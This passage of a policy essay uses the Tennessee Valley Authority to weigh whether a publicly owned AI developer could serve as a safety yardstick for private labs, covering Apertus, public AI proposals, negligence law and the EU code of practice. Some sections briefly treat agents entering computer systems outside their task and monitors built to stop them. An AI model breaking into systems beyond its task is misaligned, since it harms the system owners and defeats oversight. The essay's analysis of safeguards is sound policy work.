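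Private utilities have had serious accidents too. A reactor at the privately owned Three Mile Island plant partly melted down in 1979, and Duke Energy spilled coal ash into a North Carolina river in 2014. The TVA's history therefore does not prove that public ownership is more dangerous, but it shows that a public utility can run large risks for years without its government owner stopping it.

### Low-carbon power, little solar

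The TVA compares better with private utilities on carbon emissions, which also harm outsiders. Welton and colleagues give these figures:

| Measure | TVA | Comparison in the Southeast |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from carbon-free sources | 53% | 20% to 39% at six private companies |
| Solar capacity per customer | 200 watts | 781 to 1,710 watts at private utilities |
| Electricity saved each year by efficiency programmes | 0.01% of sales | 0.19% of sales on average |

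The TVA's carbon-free share is for 2023 and the private companies' shares come from a 2021 report, but the gap is too large for the difference in dates to matter much. The gap is mostly the result of old decisions. Nuclear power supplied 39 percent of the TVA's electricity and dams another 10 percent, while wind and solar together supplied 4 percent. The reactors that caused the TVA's worst debts and some of its worst safety problems are also the main reason for its low emissions.

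The Tennessee Valley Authority's record on prices is similarly mixed. In 2019 its household rates were lower than those of more than half of utilities, both in the region and nationally. But it had cut its efficiency programmes so far that households used a lot of electricity and their bills exceeded the national average. In 2023 it promised to spend $1.5 billion by 2027 on efficiency and managing demand.

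A publicly owned firm that does well on one kind of harm may not do well on another. A regulator could use the TVA's record to criticise private utilities' emissions, but not their investment in solar power or efficiency.

### A new board in 2025 and 2026

The TVA's plans can also change with the president, who nominates its nine directors and can dismiss them. In the spring of 2025, President Trump fired three directors appointed by President Biden. The Senate had not acted on Biden's last three nominations, so only three directors remained, according to RTO Insider's *Trump Nominates Four to TVA Board of Directors*. The board needs five to make decisions. T&D World's *TVA Appoints Four New Members to its Board of Directors* (2026) reports that the Senate confirmed four Trump nominees in December 2025 and that they took their seats in January.

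In February 2026 TVA's board voted unanimously to keep burning coal at its Kingston and Cumberland plants. An earlier board had decided to close both, and they had been due to close in 2027 and 2028 (Utility Dive). TVA (2026) described the vote as "aligning with the Administration's energy dominance strategy". Growing demand for electricity also gave the board a practical reason to keep burning coal (E&E News, *TVA board reverses coal shutdowns*). The day before the vote, Steve Cohen, a congressman from Memphis, complained that the public had received no notice of the change and no chance to comment (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, *Congressman Cohen Calls on TVA to Pause Vote on Changes*, 2026).

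By August, Trump had appointed every member of the board. That month the board approved a long-term plan under which the TVA could add up to 26 gigawatts of gas power by 2040, according to *TVA may be 'tripling' down on fossil fuels* (Eggers, 2026). Writing for the environmental group Appalachian Voices, Barnes (2026) argues in *Years in the making, TVA's long-term energy plan misses the mark* that politics and industry influenced the plan more than household customers did. In November, West Kentucky Star's *TVA solidifies leadership team* reported that Mike Skaggs, interim chief executive since April, had become the TVA's third permanent chief executive in less than two years.

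Some voters will prefer the new plans and others the old ones. Either way, private firms may not invest in matching a public firm's safety standard if the next president could abandon it.

### Low prices and an outside safety regulator

The TVA must keep its rates as low as feasible, and Congress has limited its debt to $30 billion since 1979. It has received no money from Congress since 1999, so its customers also pay for flood control and for looking after the river. Spending on this non-power work fell from about $141 million a year in the late 1990s to $65 million in 2010. These pressures give managers a reason to put off any safeguard that customers will not notice. Welton and colleagues describe cost-cutting as the TVA's dominant concern this century, although that alone does not prove it caused any particular accident.

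An outside safety regulator can resist this pressure if it has the power to stop the plant. The TVA could not restart its reactors after 1985 without the NRC's consent, and had to spend years correcting their problems. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers some wider evidence that strict review helps. Reactors that waited longer for an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, even after the study adjusted for many other differences. Longer reviews may have uncovered more faults, but the correlation does not prove this.

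The EPA has had less success with the TVA's coal plants. It forced the TVA to clean their smoke only after years of resistance. The difference suggests that the power to withhold permission to operate is a stronger tool than a fine, especially against a public firm that can pass the fine on to its customers. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) lists stronger incentives and practical help with compliance as alternatives to privatisation.

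### Unreviewed decisions and published accounts

The NRC and the EPA regulate the TVA's safety and pollution, but no outside body approves its rates or its long-term plan. A private utility usually has to defend its plan before a state commission, where opponents can demand documents and question witnesses. The TVA's own board approves its plan after consulting an invited group of 24 people, who must keep what they learn confidential. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that judges could not review the TVA's rates, because the law gave no clear standard for doing so.

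The TVA's freedom to set its own rates weakens the penalty for mistakes. A commission can refuse to let a private utility charge customers for an accident it should have prevented, so shareholders bear the cost. The TVA has no shareholders, so its customers pay unless Congress does. But outside review of rates can also harm safety, because a commission that wants low prices may refuse to let a utility charge for safeguards.

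Published accounts are a weaker remedy. The TVA has published its finances since the 1930s, but nobody could have learned from them that the wall at Kingston was weak. A firm serving as a safety yardstick would need to publish its inspections, near misses and test results, and someone outside the firm would need the power to act on them. Bizet's French results suggest that scrutiny without such power improves plants' reporting more than their safety.

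Even a duty to consult the public may have little effect if courts enforce it late. In *TVA broke law in building Kingston gas plant, court ruling finds*, Eggers (2026) reports that the TVA committed billions of dollars to gas at Kingston years before it formally decided to build a plant there. A federal court ruled in September 2026 that the TVA's environmental review had broken the law, but construction of the $2.5 billion plant was already under way, and the TVA planned to appeal.

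### Political owners and independent boards

Congress tried to make the TVA more businesslike with a law that took effect in 2005. The law replaced three full-time directors with nine part-time ones, who serve five-year terms and choose a chief executive. The reform has not made the board very independent. The directors rely on the chief executive's staff for nearly all their information, and the president can fire them before their terms end. Trump removed two directors in 2020, after the TVA planned to outsource 120 technology jobs, and the remaining directors quickly dropped the plan.

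That case shows that political control can be useful, because the president got a public firm to change course within days. Biden, by contrast, wanted the electricity industry to eliminate its carbon emissions by 2035, but the TVA kept planning gas plants while his nominees waited for the Senate. A board that is free to resist the president can block efforts to make the firm safer as well as efforts to make it less safe.

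A better arrangement might be to write the safety duty into law, protect directors from dismissal except for misconduct, and give the board its own technical staff. Welton and colleagues favour a clearer mission and a stronger board, though they want more political accountability rather than less. The TVA has never tried this combination, so there is no record of how well it would work.

### A government that regulates its own firm

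When a government owns one competitor and regulates them all, it has a reason to treat its own firm leniently. The usual remedy is to separate the two jobs. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress split it up, giving promotion to one agency and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC was later firm with the TVA, which suggests that the separation helped.

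But separate agencies still answer to the same government. Federal regulators cited the TVA's Cumberland coal plant for violations in 2017 and 2023, and in 2026 the federal government pledged more than $46 million to keep it running, according to Space Daily's *The Cumberland Fossil Plant in Tennessee was supposed to be shutting down* (2026). Private plants also received federal support. Stella (2026), in *Trump Administration’s Coal Investments Breathe New Life Into Plants With Repeated Violations*, counts twelve coal plants that got federal money, at least three with repeated violations. A regulator's independence can also be fragile. In June 2025, Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner.

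In 1977 Wilson and Rachal, whose work Konisky and Teodoro develop, doubted that a government could regulate itself, writing that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". The NRC's record with the TVA's reactors makes that look too pessimistic, but the leniency that Konisky and Teodoro found is a problem for a safety yardstick. If regulators fine a public firm less often than a private one for the same violations, its record of fines will make it look safer than it is. A comparison with private firms should instead use counts of accidents and violations, checked by someone outside the government.

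## Whether a public AI developer could be a comparable competitor

The TVA and neighbouring private utilities, such as Tennessee Electric Power, sold the same product, electricity, so the two sides could argue about cost alone. AI models differ much more from one another. If a public developer released a model with an excellent safety record, the private labs could answer that it was harmless only because it was not very capable.

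They might well be right. Suppose testers send two models 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. The public model gives usable help 3 times and the private one 8 times, so the public model looks safer. The testers then switch off both models' safeguards and try again. Now the public model helps 4 times and the private one 70 times. The share of dangerous answers that the safeguards prevent is

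(dangerous answers without safeguards − dangerous answers with them) / dangerous answers without safeguards

This comes to 25 percent for the public model and 89 percent for the private one. The private lab has done far better safety work, but its model is still more dangerous.

A public model is a fair yardstick for a particular danger only if, without its safeguards, it would be about as dangerous as the private models. It could meet this condition for some dangers but not others. For example, both weak and strong models can leak personal data from their training text, but only a strong model can help much with a difficult cyberattack. Outsiders can check how dangerous the public model would be without its safeguards if the developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that training produces. To check a closed private model, they need the lab's cooperation or a regulator's order.

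### Apertus and other publicly backed models

Switzerland has the best-documented public AI developer. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released the first version in September 2025. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* says the programme behind the model started in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU hours, each an hour's use of one AI chip. The programme also received CHF 20 million from the ETH Domain, the group of federal institutions that includes both universities. The main training run lasted about three months and used more than 6 million GPU hours. According to SATW's *Compliant by design*, more than 100 scientists created the model, and the electricity for training alone cost over CHF 1 million.

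According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website, the developers publish the training data, the code and the principles that guide the model's behaviour. They also respect requests to opt out of training, remove personal information and try to stop the model from memorising text. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, called Apertus a "blueprint" for trustworthy models in EPFL's *Apertus*, the announcement of the first version. He was describing a standard of practice that other developers could copy, and Apertus can set that standard without beating them in the market.

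Most of these practices protect privacy and copyright. The developers also tested the model for toxic language, social bias and whether it would answer harmful requests. But developers whose model is far less capable than the best models of the time have little opportunity to show how to control a very capable one.

Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out, according to an estimate that Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports from an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses it. The project's technical report, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, compares it with other publicly backed models and with two that private companies let anyone download:

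| Model | Owner or main public backer | Competition mathematics (% correct) | Graduate-level science (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss federal universities | 31 | 31 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | European Union | 38 | 29 |
| K2 | Abu Dhabi's AI university | 41 | 30 |
| Salamandra 7B | Spain | 5 | 27 |
| ALLaM 7B (preview) | Saudi Arabia | 16 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 60 | 60 |
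| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | 68 | 47 |

Guessing would score about 25 percent on the science test, so none of the public models did much better than chance. The mathematics comparison is a little unfair to Apertus, because most of the other models had an extra stage of training that improves mathematical performance. The scores are also more than a year old. Still, the two private models were already free to download, and neither company had to match anything to stay ahead. Hernández-Cano and colleagues class all five public models as fully open, meaning their developers publish the data and code as well as the weights. This lets outsiders inspect the models, but it isn't a safeguard in itself.

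Version 1.5 of Apertus, released in July 2026, reasons better than the first version and accepts images and audio. Ibrahim found that it had narrowed but not closed the gap. Artificialy considers it behind other downloadable models at agentic work, in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself. Liip, a Zurich software agency, has not yet used Apertus for clients because the model's answers too often go beyond the sources they are supposed to rely on.

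By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus four million times, and its community lead knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project. About 40 percent of its training data is in languages other than English. The canton of Ticino is moving its translation of administrative documents to the model, and the canton's migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in several languages. For this kind of work, a public model can already compete with private ones, partly because of how it handles data.

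In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), project leader Imanol Schlag says that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". He wants to give organisations something transparent to build on. AI Singapore has built on it in its SEA-LION project, which adapts Apertus and other existing models to Southeast Asian languages. Adapting a model is much cheaper than training one from scratch.

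Many other governments have public AI programmes but no public developer. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) examined nine governments and found four approaches. Some governments obtain AI from private companies, as in the American pilot programme for researchers, which relied on donations from firms including Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Others, such as Canada, pay for networks of research institutes. China works largely through companies over which the state has influence. Only the fourth approach, which they call public options, involves a government building and running its own AI resources alongside private ones. A programme that gets its models from OpenAI and Anthropic can give researchers useful access, but it can hardly serve as a yardstick for those two companies.

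### The cost of catching up

If the Swiss had rented their chips at $2 to $3 an hour, the main training run for Apertus would have cost $12 million to $18 million, excluding staff, failed experiments and the smaller model. Leading private labs rarely publish their training costs. If a frontier run costs $1 billion, an assumption that is probably low for companies that build data centres costing several billion, it would cost 55 to 85 times as much as the Swiss run. A developer that wanted to stay at the frontier would soon have to pay for another.

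*How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) proposes a public AI agency for the United States, roughly the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. At the assumed price of $1 billion, one frontier run would leave the agency $650 million, or about $190,000 per staff member, to cover salaries, offices and the computing needed to serve the public. The agency could afford a series of good models, but probably not the best ones.

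Sanders and his co-authors considered such a budget small compared with the $50 billion Congress approved in 2022 to support American chip-making. A government willing to spend on that scale could pay for frontier training. Taiwan, which they offered as a precedent, had invested a little over $7 million in its own language model.

Money would not remove every obstacle. Switzerland bought its chips before the United States restricted exports of them, as SATW points out, and a country starting later might not be able to buy enough. Apertus already takes up a large share of Switzerland's public computing, and people there disagree about whether it should. Its developers also give up some data that private labs might use. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that this restriction affects the performance of any truly open model. Some of the gap between Apertus and private models therefore comes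 from its developers' data standards and the rest from having fewer resources, but the test scores don't show how much is due to each.

### What supporters of public AI expect

The American proposals date from 2024 and differ in how a public model is meant to affect private labs. Sanders and colleagues come closest to Roosevelt's yardstick. They want a federal agency to build general-purpose models and offer them to the public at a reasonable price. These models would set "a baseline of price, quality, and ethical development practices" that companies would have to match or beat. By ethical practices they mostly mean using data with permission, treating workers fairly and letting the public influence how a model behaves. They mention reducing harm but say little about the dangers of very capable models.

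The weak point is the claim that companies would have to match these practices. A company must match a lower price if its customers will otherwise leave, but it has to match better treatment of the people who label its training data only if customers know about it and care enough to switch, possibly to a weaker model. The argument about price has also become harder to make, because Meta and Alibaba already give away models that are stronger than Apertus was at its launch. A free public model of that standard therefore puts little new pressure on prices.

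Safety plays a larger part in *Public AI*, a white paper by the Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for publicly controlled AI. It argues that private firms cut corners as they race one another, while public developers could develop high standards for safe design, which others could adopt or governments could make compulsory. If a government makes a standard compulsory, the public firm no longer needs to win customers, only to show that the standard is workable. On price and access, the paper claims that a good low-cost public provider would force large companies to treat their customers fairly.

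Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, rely more on the threat of public production than on comparison with it. They argue that companies will offer the government better prices and deliver on time if they know it can build its own systems. The government wouldn't have to sell its AI to the public for this to work, because the companies would fear losing its contracts. This pressure applies to price and delivery for one large customer, but not to the safety of what the companies sell to everyone else.

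They argue that private labs invest too little in safety research because everyone shares the benefit, so the government should do it and needs its own frontier models to do so. They would also prefer public employees to be the first to encounter a dangerously capable system, because the government could keep it in a classified facility, has long experience with nuclear weapons and disease samples, and would be under less pressure to release it. Alongside public AI, they want to regulate private AI companies like utilities, for example by stopping cloud providers from favouring particular customers.

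Neither the Public AI Network nor Sanders and colleagues say how capable a public model must be before private labs would have to respond to it. The question is easier for Sitaraman and Pascal because they want a public developer at the frontier, but they have to show that a government could build one.

### Staff, budgets and political control

Lockwood does not believe a public AI developer could be a comparable competitor. He works in AI infrastructure and previously worked on government supercomputers. His *A critique of the call for public AI* is a line-by-line reply to Sitaraman and Pascal, and his main objection is about staff. Sitaraman and Pascal hoped for affordable employees who believed in the mission, but Lockwood answers that nobody with the necessary skills is affordable. To compete with industry, he says, the government would have to pay some researchers more than it pays the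 president. Even then, he thinks slow decisions and colleagues who cannot be fired would drive the best researchers away.

He also doubts that public computing is reliable enough. An idle data centre full of AI chips loses a lot of money, and an American government laboratory may have to stop work when Congress fails to pass a budget. He calls it "not tractable" for the government to build its own frontier models for safety research. He would prefer it to work with private AI labs, as it has long worked with the companies that build its supercomputers.

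Sitaraman and Pascal anticipated some of this. They cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the rapid development of Covid vaccines as proof that the government can move fast when it must, and they see hiring technical staff as a benefit in itself. Sanders and colleagues also cite space telescopes and particle colliders. Lockwood replies that the government led the way to the Moon because there was no profit in going there. In AI, it would be competing for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

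This is a strong reply. Sanders and colleagues concede that the Webb space telescope ran billions of dollars over budget and decades late, but it had no private rival when it finally opened, whereas an AI model two years late would have many. Apertus weakens one of Lockwood's doubts. He wanted to see a leading government supercomputer train a model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights) to completion. The Swiss have used one to train Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, about a fourteenth as many. They also avoided much of the hiring problem because their universities already employed the researchers. But Sitaraman and Parek warn that a research network of this kind would need to become enormous to compete with private companies for talent.

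In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer objects to both the aim and the means. He argues that an industry discovers which ideas work through competition. If the government owned AI companies, officials would decide which firms and technical approaches to support, and they might also gain power over speech. He would address the risks through general regulation and broad taxes. The American debate in 2026 has mostly been about shares in private labs, including the 50 percent stake Senator Bernie Sanders proposed, and such shares would not create a competitor.

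Much of Thierer's argument is therefore about a different policy. A public developer that competes with private labs leaves them free to try whatever they like and adds one more approach. That answer works only if the government doesn't protect its own firm, and a government that also regulates the industry has a motive to protect it. In response to the case for general regulation, Sanders and colleagues argue that Congress was unlikely to pass any soon, so public AI was worth building in the meantime. They add that a public developer must not change direction with every new president, but they don't explain how to prevent this.

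### A developer at the frontier

A public developer at the frontier would be the fairest yardstick. Nobody could say that its model was safe only because it was weak, and its researchers could study dangers that appear only in the most capable systems. If it installed an expensive safeguard and still kept up with private labs, those labs would find it hard to claim that they couldn't afford the same safeguard.

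Keeping up with private labs would limit how careful a public developer could be. Suppose private labs each produce a new generation of models every six months, and the public developer adds two months of safety work to every cycle. After two years the public developer has produced three generations to the private labs' four. After four years it is two generations behind, and the gap keeps growing. If it can instead do the safety work while it trains the next model, it releases every model two months late but never falls further behind. A public developer could therefore stay at the frontier with a long testing period before release, but it could not do so if its safety work slowed each round of development, unless its rivals slowed down too.

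A public developer would also be another competitor in the race, and in simple race models a new entrant can lead private labs to take more risk even if the entrant is cautious. Sitaraman and Pascal hope that public employees will be the first to encounter a superintelligent system, but this makes the problem worse because the public developer would have to win the race. Lockwood thinks the hope is misplaced anyway, since private labs guard their most advanced work at least as closely as a classified facility would.

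A government could avoid adding a competitor by buying an existing lab. It would get the staff and computers at once, though the best researchers might then leave. The purchase would cost far more than any budget in these proposals.

Secrecy is a further difficulty. A yardstick is useful only if people can see it, but a developer in a classified facility could publish little about its methods. Even an unclassified developer might be wrong to release its model as the Swiss do, since anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Sitaraman and Pascal set aside the dispute over whether powerful models should be open. A public developer at the frontier would have to settle that question for its own models, and might tell outsiders little more than private labs do.

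### A developer behind the frontier

A developer one or two years behind avoids most of these problems. It costs far less and can publish nearly everything. Private labs are unlikely to speed up because of it, but they are also unlikely to lose many customers to it, so it would put little competitive pressure on them, except in areas such as translating confidential documents. Private schools in Punjab likewise ignored the worst public schools, even those that were improving.

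Such a developer can still measure how much a safety practice reduces a model's performance. It could train two copies of a small model, one on all the data it can collect and one on the same data without the material whose owners have opted out. The difference in their scores would be the performance lost by excluding that material. Private labs have little reason to publish that experiment, especially if the loss turns out to be small.

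How far the result applies to a frontier lab depends on how the compute needed for safety tests grows with the size of the model. Suppose a set of tests takes 200,000 GPU hours, about 3 percent of the main Apertus run. If the tests take the same number of GPU hours for any model, they would use less than 0.1 percent as much compute as a run 50 times as large. If the GPU hours rise in proportion to the run, the share stays at 3 percent. But more capable models may need new kinds of test, and then the share could rise. The public developer could get some idea of which is true by repeating the tests on models of several sizes, though the pattern might not continue up to the frontier.

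A public developer might narrow the gap with private labs cheaply by starting with a strong model that a private company has already released, as AI Singapore does with some of its models. It could then spend its money on safeguards instead of basic training, and test them on a model much closer to what private labs sell. It could not learn about safer ways to choose training data, because the private company would already have made that choice. The arrangement would also end if companies stopped releasing their best downloadable models.

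For most governments this is the better design. The case for building a frontier model is strongest if the worst dangers appear only in the most capable models, because work on a weaker one would not then show how to control them. But even then, a government might learn more for its money by paying its own researchers to test private labs' models, provided the labs gave them full access or were legally required to.

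## What would make private AI labs match a public developer's safety practices

A public AI developer could publish what its safeguards cost and give its methods away, but it could not order private labs to adopt them. Others would have to act, such as customers demanding the same practices or courts and regulators requiring them.

Suppose a public developer builds a monitor that watches an AI agent at work and stops it from entering computer systems outside its task. A private lab considers doing the same. It expects to spend $20 million a year on engineers and $20 million on computing, and to lose $10 million in profit because false alarms annoy customers. The monitor would save it only $15 million a year in accidents that it would have to pay for itself, so the lab does without. This is how the calculation might change:

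| Step | Yearly cost to the lab | Yearly gain to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Before the public developer acts | $50 million | $15 million |
| Public developer publishes its results | $42 million | $15 million |
| Public developer releases its code | $27 million | $15 million |
| Large customers require a monitor | $27 million | $25 million |
| Courts make labs pay for leaving it out | $27 million | $45 million |

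The monitor becomes worth installing only at the last step, which works partly because the earlier ones made the monitor cheaper.

### Published results and free methods

In the example, the public developer publishes results in which its monitor seldom interrupts legitimate work, so the lab lowers its estimate of lost profit from $10 million to $2 million.

A safeguard can add expense, slow a system down or make it less capable, and a useful report would measure each of these effects separately. If a monitor adds a tenth of a second to every action and an agent takes 2,000 actions to finish a job, the job takes more than three minutes longer. That delay might matter to a lab selling quick programming help, but hardly to one whose agents work overnight.

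Results like these can persuade only a lab that had overestimated the cost, and they may not apply to that lab's models. A public agent weaker than the lab's might seldom need to enter an unfamiliar system, so its monitor would raise few false alarms. If false alarms cost the private lab five times as much as the public results suggest, it is back to losing $10 million. An honest public developer would also sometimes report that a safeguard is expensive, giving private labs a good reason not to adopt it.

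Free methods lower the cost of matching the public developer's practices. With the developer's code, the lab in the example spends $5 million a year on engineers instead of $20 million, though it still has to pay for computing and adapt the code to its own systems. Attackers can study the code too, so the developer might have to share some details only with labs that agree to protect them. Private labs may also do less safety research themselves in response, as some models of shared research predict.

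Labs adopt a free method most readily when it improves their products. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. The work was partly safety research, but the large labs all came to use versions of the method mainly because it made chatbots more useful. Labs have less reason to adopt a monitor that only prevents harm to people who don't use the product.

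### What customers can demand

A government department or a bank can require a safeguard in its contracts with private AI labs, much as the TVA's contracts with towns fixed the prices the towns charged households. A public developer makes this requirement less risky for the buyer by showing that it can be met. It can also supply the contract wording and a test of whether the seller has complied.

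In the example, customers worth $10 million a year in profit insist on a monitor. That still isn't enough to make the lab install it for everyone. But if these customers account for a fifth of its business, the lab can keep them more cheaply by running the monitor for them alone, which would leave everyone else with the old, less safe product. Engineers would still cost $5 million, but computing would cost only $4 million and false alarms $0.4 million, for a total of $9.4 million. The lab would keep the $10 million in profit and save another $3 million by avoiding a fifth of its accidents.

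A lab can't as easily limit a safeguard to the customers who demand it when the safeguard is part of training, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. It could train a second model without the safeguard, but that would usually cost far more than running a monitor for some accounts. Customers are therefore more likely to change a lab's practice for everyone by making demands about training than by asking for monitoring.

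Customers also need bargaining power, which they may lack when few companies can offer the kind of model they want. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic was restricting its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, including banks and large technology companies, and had just admitted another 150 organisations. A bank waiting for access to such a model is in a weak position to set terms.

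### A court case about tugboat radios

A lab that leaves out a safeguard might defend itself in court by showing that most other labs leave it out too. American courts have had a precedent for rejecting this defence since 1932.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on March 8 they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale struck the next day, and each tug lost a barge and its cargo. The cargo owners argued that the tugs were unseaworthy because they had no radios that could receive the weather forecasts, according to the Southern District of New York's trial ruling, *The T.J. Hooper* (1931).

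Judge Learned Hand, writing on appeal in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), noted that a station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day. Four other tows had taken shelter after the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter had he received such a report. Both masters had their own radios, but neither worked. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios.

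Hand accepted that reasonable care usually means doing what others in the trade do. But he refused to let a trade set its own test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. When some people thought a device necessary, a court could find that they were right and the others too careless. He held the tugs' owner liable because the tugs were unseaworthy, but later courts and textbooks have treated his opinion as a general rule about negligence.

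The judge relied mainly on four facts. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, they gave warnings that a tug could get in no other way, and a warning would have prevented this loss. A public AI developer could help prove similar facts about a safeguard, even without authority over private labs. The company that supplied its tugs with radios had no authority over its rivals either, but its practice helped show that they had been careless.

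In a 1947 case Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that without the monitor there is a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that does $4 billion of harm to outsiders. P × L is then $40 million. While the monitor costs $50 million, the lab can reasonably leave it out. Once the public developer's results and code have lowered the cost to $27 million, leaving it out is negligent. If the victims would have an even chance of winning in court, the lab can expect to pay $20 million a year on average in damages, which is the increase in the last row of the table.

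The public developer's work therefore saves the lab $23 million a year if the lab installs the monitor and exposes it to $20 million a year in expected damages otherwise.

This route has serious gaps. A court can act only after somebody has suffered harm and sued, which is too late if the first accident is a catastrophe. The victims must also show that the safeguard would have prevented their loss. In Hand's case, a master said he would have taken shelter. The victims of a cyberattack might struggle to prove that the attackers used a particular model, or that a monitor would have caught them. If an attack costs a million people $50 each, few of them will sue on their own.

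The lab can also argue that its models are too different from the public developer's to be held to the same practices. Hand limited his reasoning to tugs towing heavy barges on a line half a mile long, and left open what other vessels needed. But the difference can also count against the lab. Those tugs needed radios more than other ships did because they could barely manoeuvre, and a lab whose model is more dangerous than the public developer's may likewise need more protection.

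Obeying one safety law also does not excuse a firm from taking other precautions. A statute already dealt with radio transmitters for calling for help, but Hand considered it irrelevant because the tugs had lacked receivers for getting news. Similarly, an AI lab that had followed a rule about stolen models would have a poor defence if its agent broke into a hospital's computers.

### The European Union's "state of the art"

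The European Union can act before an accident. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers arising from those models' capabilities. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published on July 10, 2025.

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but those that don't must comply with the AI Act by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signing reduces a company's paperwork and gives it more legal certainty. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), Meta declined to sign, saying that the code could harm innovation in Europe.

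In several places, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to meet the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice". This definition rules out the tug owners' defence that they had followed ordinary practice. If ordinary practice were the standard, labs could keep it low by collectively not improving their practices. Under the Code's definition, a public developer that advanced the state of the art could raise the standard for every signatory, even if no private lab had followed it yet.

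But the chapter applies this standard to only some requirements. Signatories must have a state-of-the-art framework for managing risk and use state-of-the-art methods to test their models, work out how harm could happen, and estimate its likelihood and severity. The safeguards themselves need only be "appropriate", which includes withstanding attempts to defeat them. Under an introductory clause, "appropriate" will often mean at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

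A public developer would therefore affect private labs more directly by inventing a better test than a better safeguard. If it found a more reliable way to measure how often agents enter systems they shouldn't, signatories would have to use that method or one at least as good, whereas a lab could respond to a better monitor by arguing that its own was still appropriate. Samwald and colleagues also want regulators to recognise a company's alternative method as an advance when it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently.

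Somebody still has to decide when a new practice has become the state of the art. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a proposal written with an Oxford research group, argues that anyone, including academics and civil society, can advance the state of the art as long as others can check their claims. Under its three proposed tests, developers must be able to adopt the practice, its benefits must justify the burden, and independent experts must be able to verify that it works. The EU's AI Office would then assess the evidence and keep a register of current practices.

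A public developer that published its code, costs and test results would be in a good position to meet all three criteria. But the Future Society's process is only a recommendation. Without a similar process, a lab and the AI Office could argue for months over whether a new test had become the standard, and by then the lab might have released another model.

The code's history shows that written practices can become legal expectations. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared the code's third draft with AI companies' own documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. The drafters were therefore mostly asking all developers for things that several private labs had already described in writing, without a public developer's example to follow.

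### When a safe model reduces other companies' duties

The code also compares new models with models already judged safe. Unlike a yardstick, this comparison is meant to let a company do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one.

A company compares its own model with the earlier one, called a safe reference model, on one danger at a time, such as cyberattacks. The reference model must have been on sale before the safety chapter came out, or its developer must have completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no good reason to think it unsafe.

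A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions. The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. And nothing known about its design, behaviour or safeguards would make it materially more dangerous. If the model qualifies, the company doesn't have to get independent outside experts to evaluate it for that danger before release, or give such experts free access to it afterwards.

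A public model could easily serve as a reference, because its developer can publish everything another company needs to know. Apertus, the Swiss public model, came out two months after the chapter, so it could qualify only through a full assessment. Suppose a public model passes that assessment and scores 70 on a test of hacking ability. A company whose model scores 65 could skip the outside evaluation for cyberattacks, but a frontier lab whose model scores 90 could not. The public model would save smaller companies money and leave the leading labs' duties unchanged.

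This arrangement avoids duplicate testing, but it also spreads mistakes. If the public developer judged its own model too generously, every company relying on that judgement would skip tests its own model needed. When a reference model loses its status, companies relying on it have six months to find another or complete the tests they skipped.

Signatories to the code must protect their models' weights from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. This makes some sense because a thief could download the better model instead. But if a public developer released the weights of a very strong model, the code would no longer require labs to protect the weights of any weaker model. A public developer that wanted private labs to improve their security would do better to keep its strongest weights private.

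### The White House accord

The United States has so far relied on promises. The White House (2024) reports that President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023 and that Apple joined them in July 2024. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a new accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

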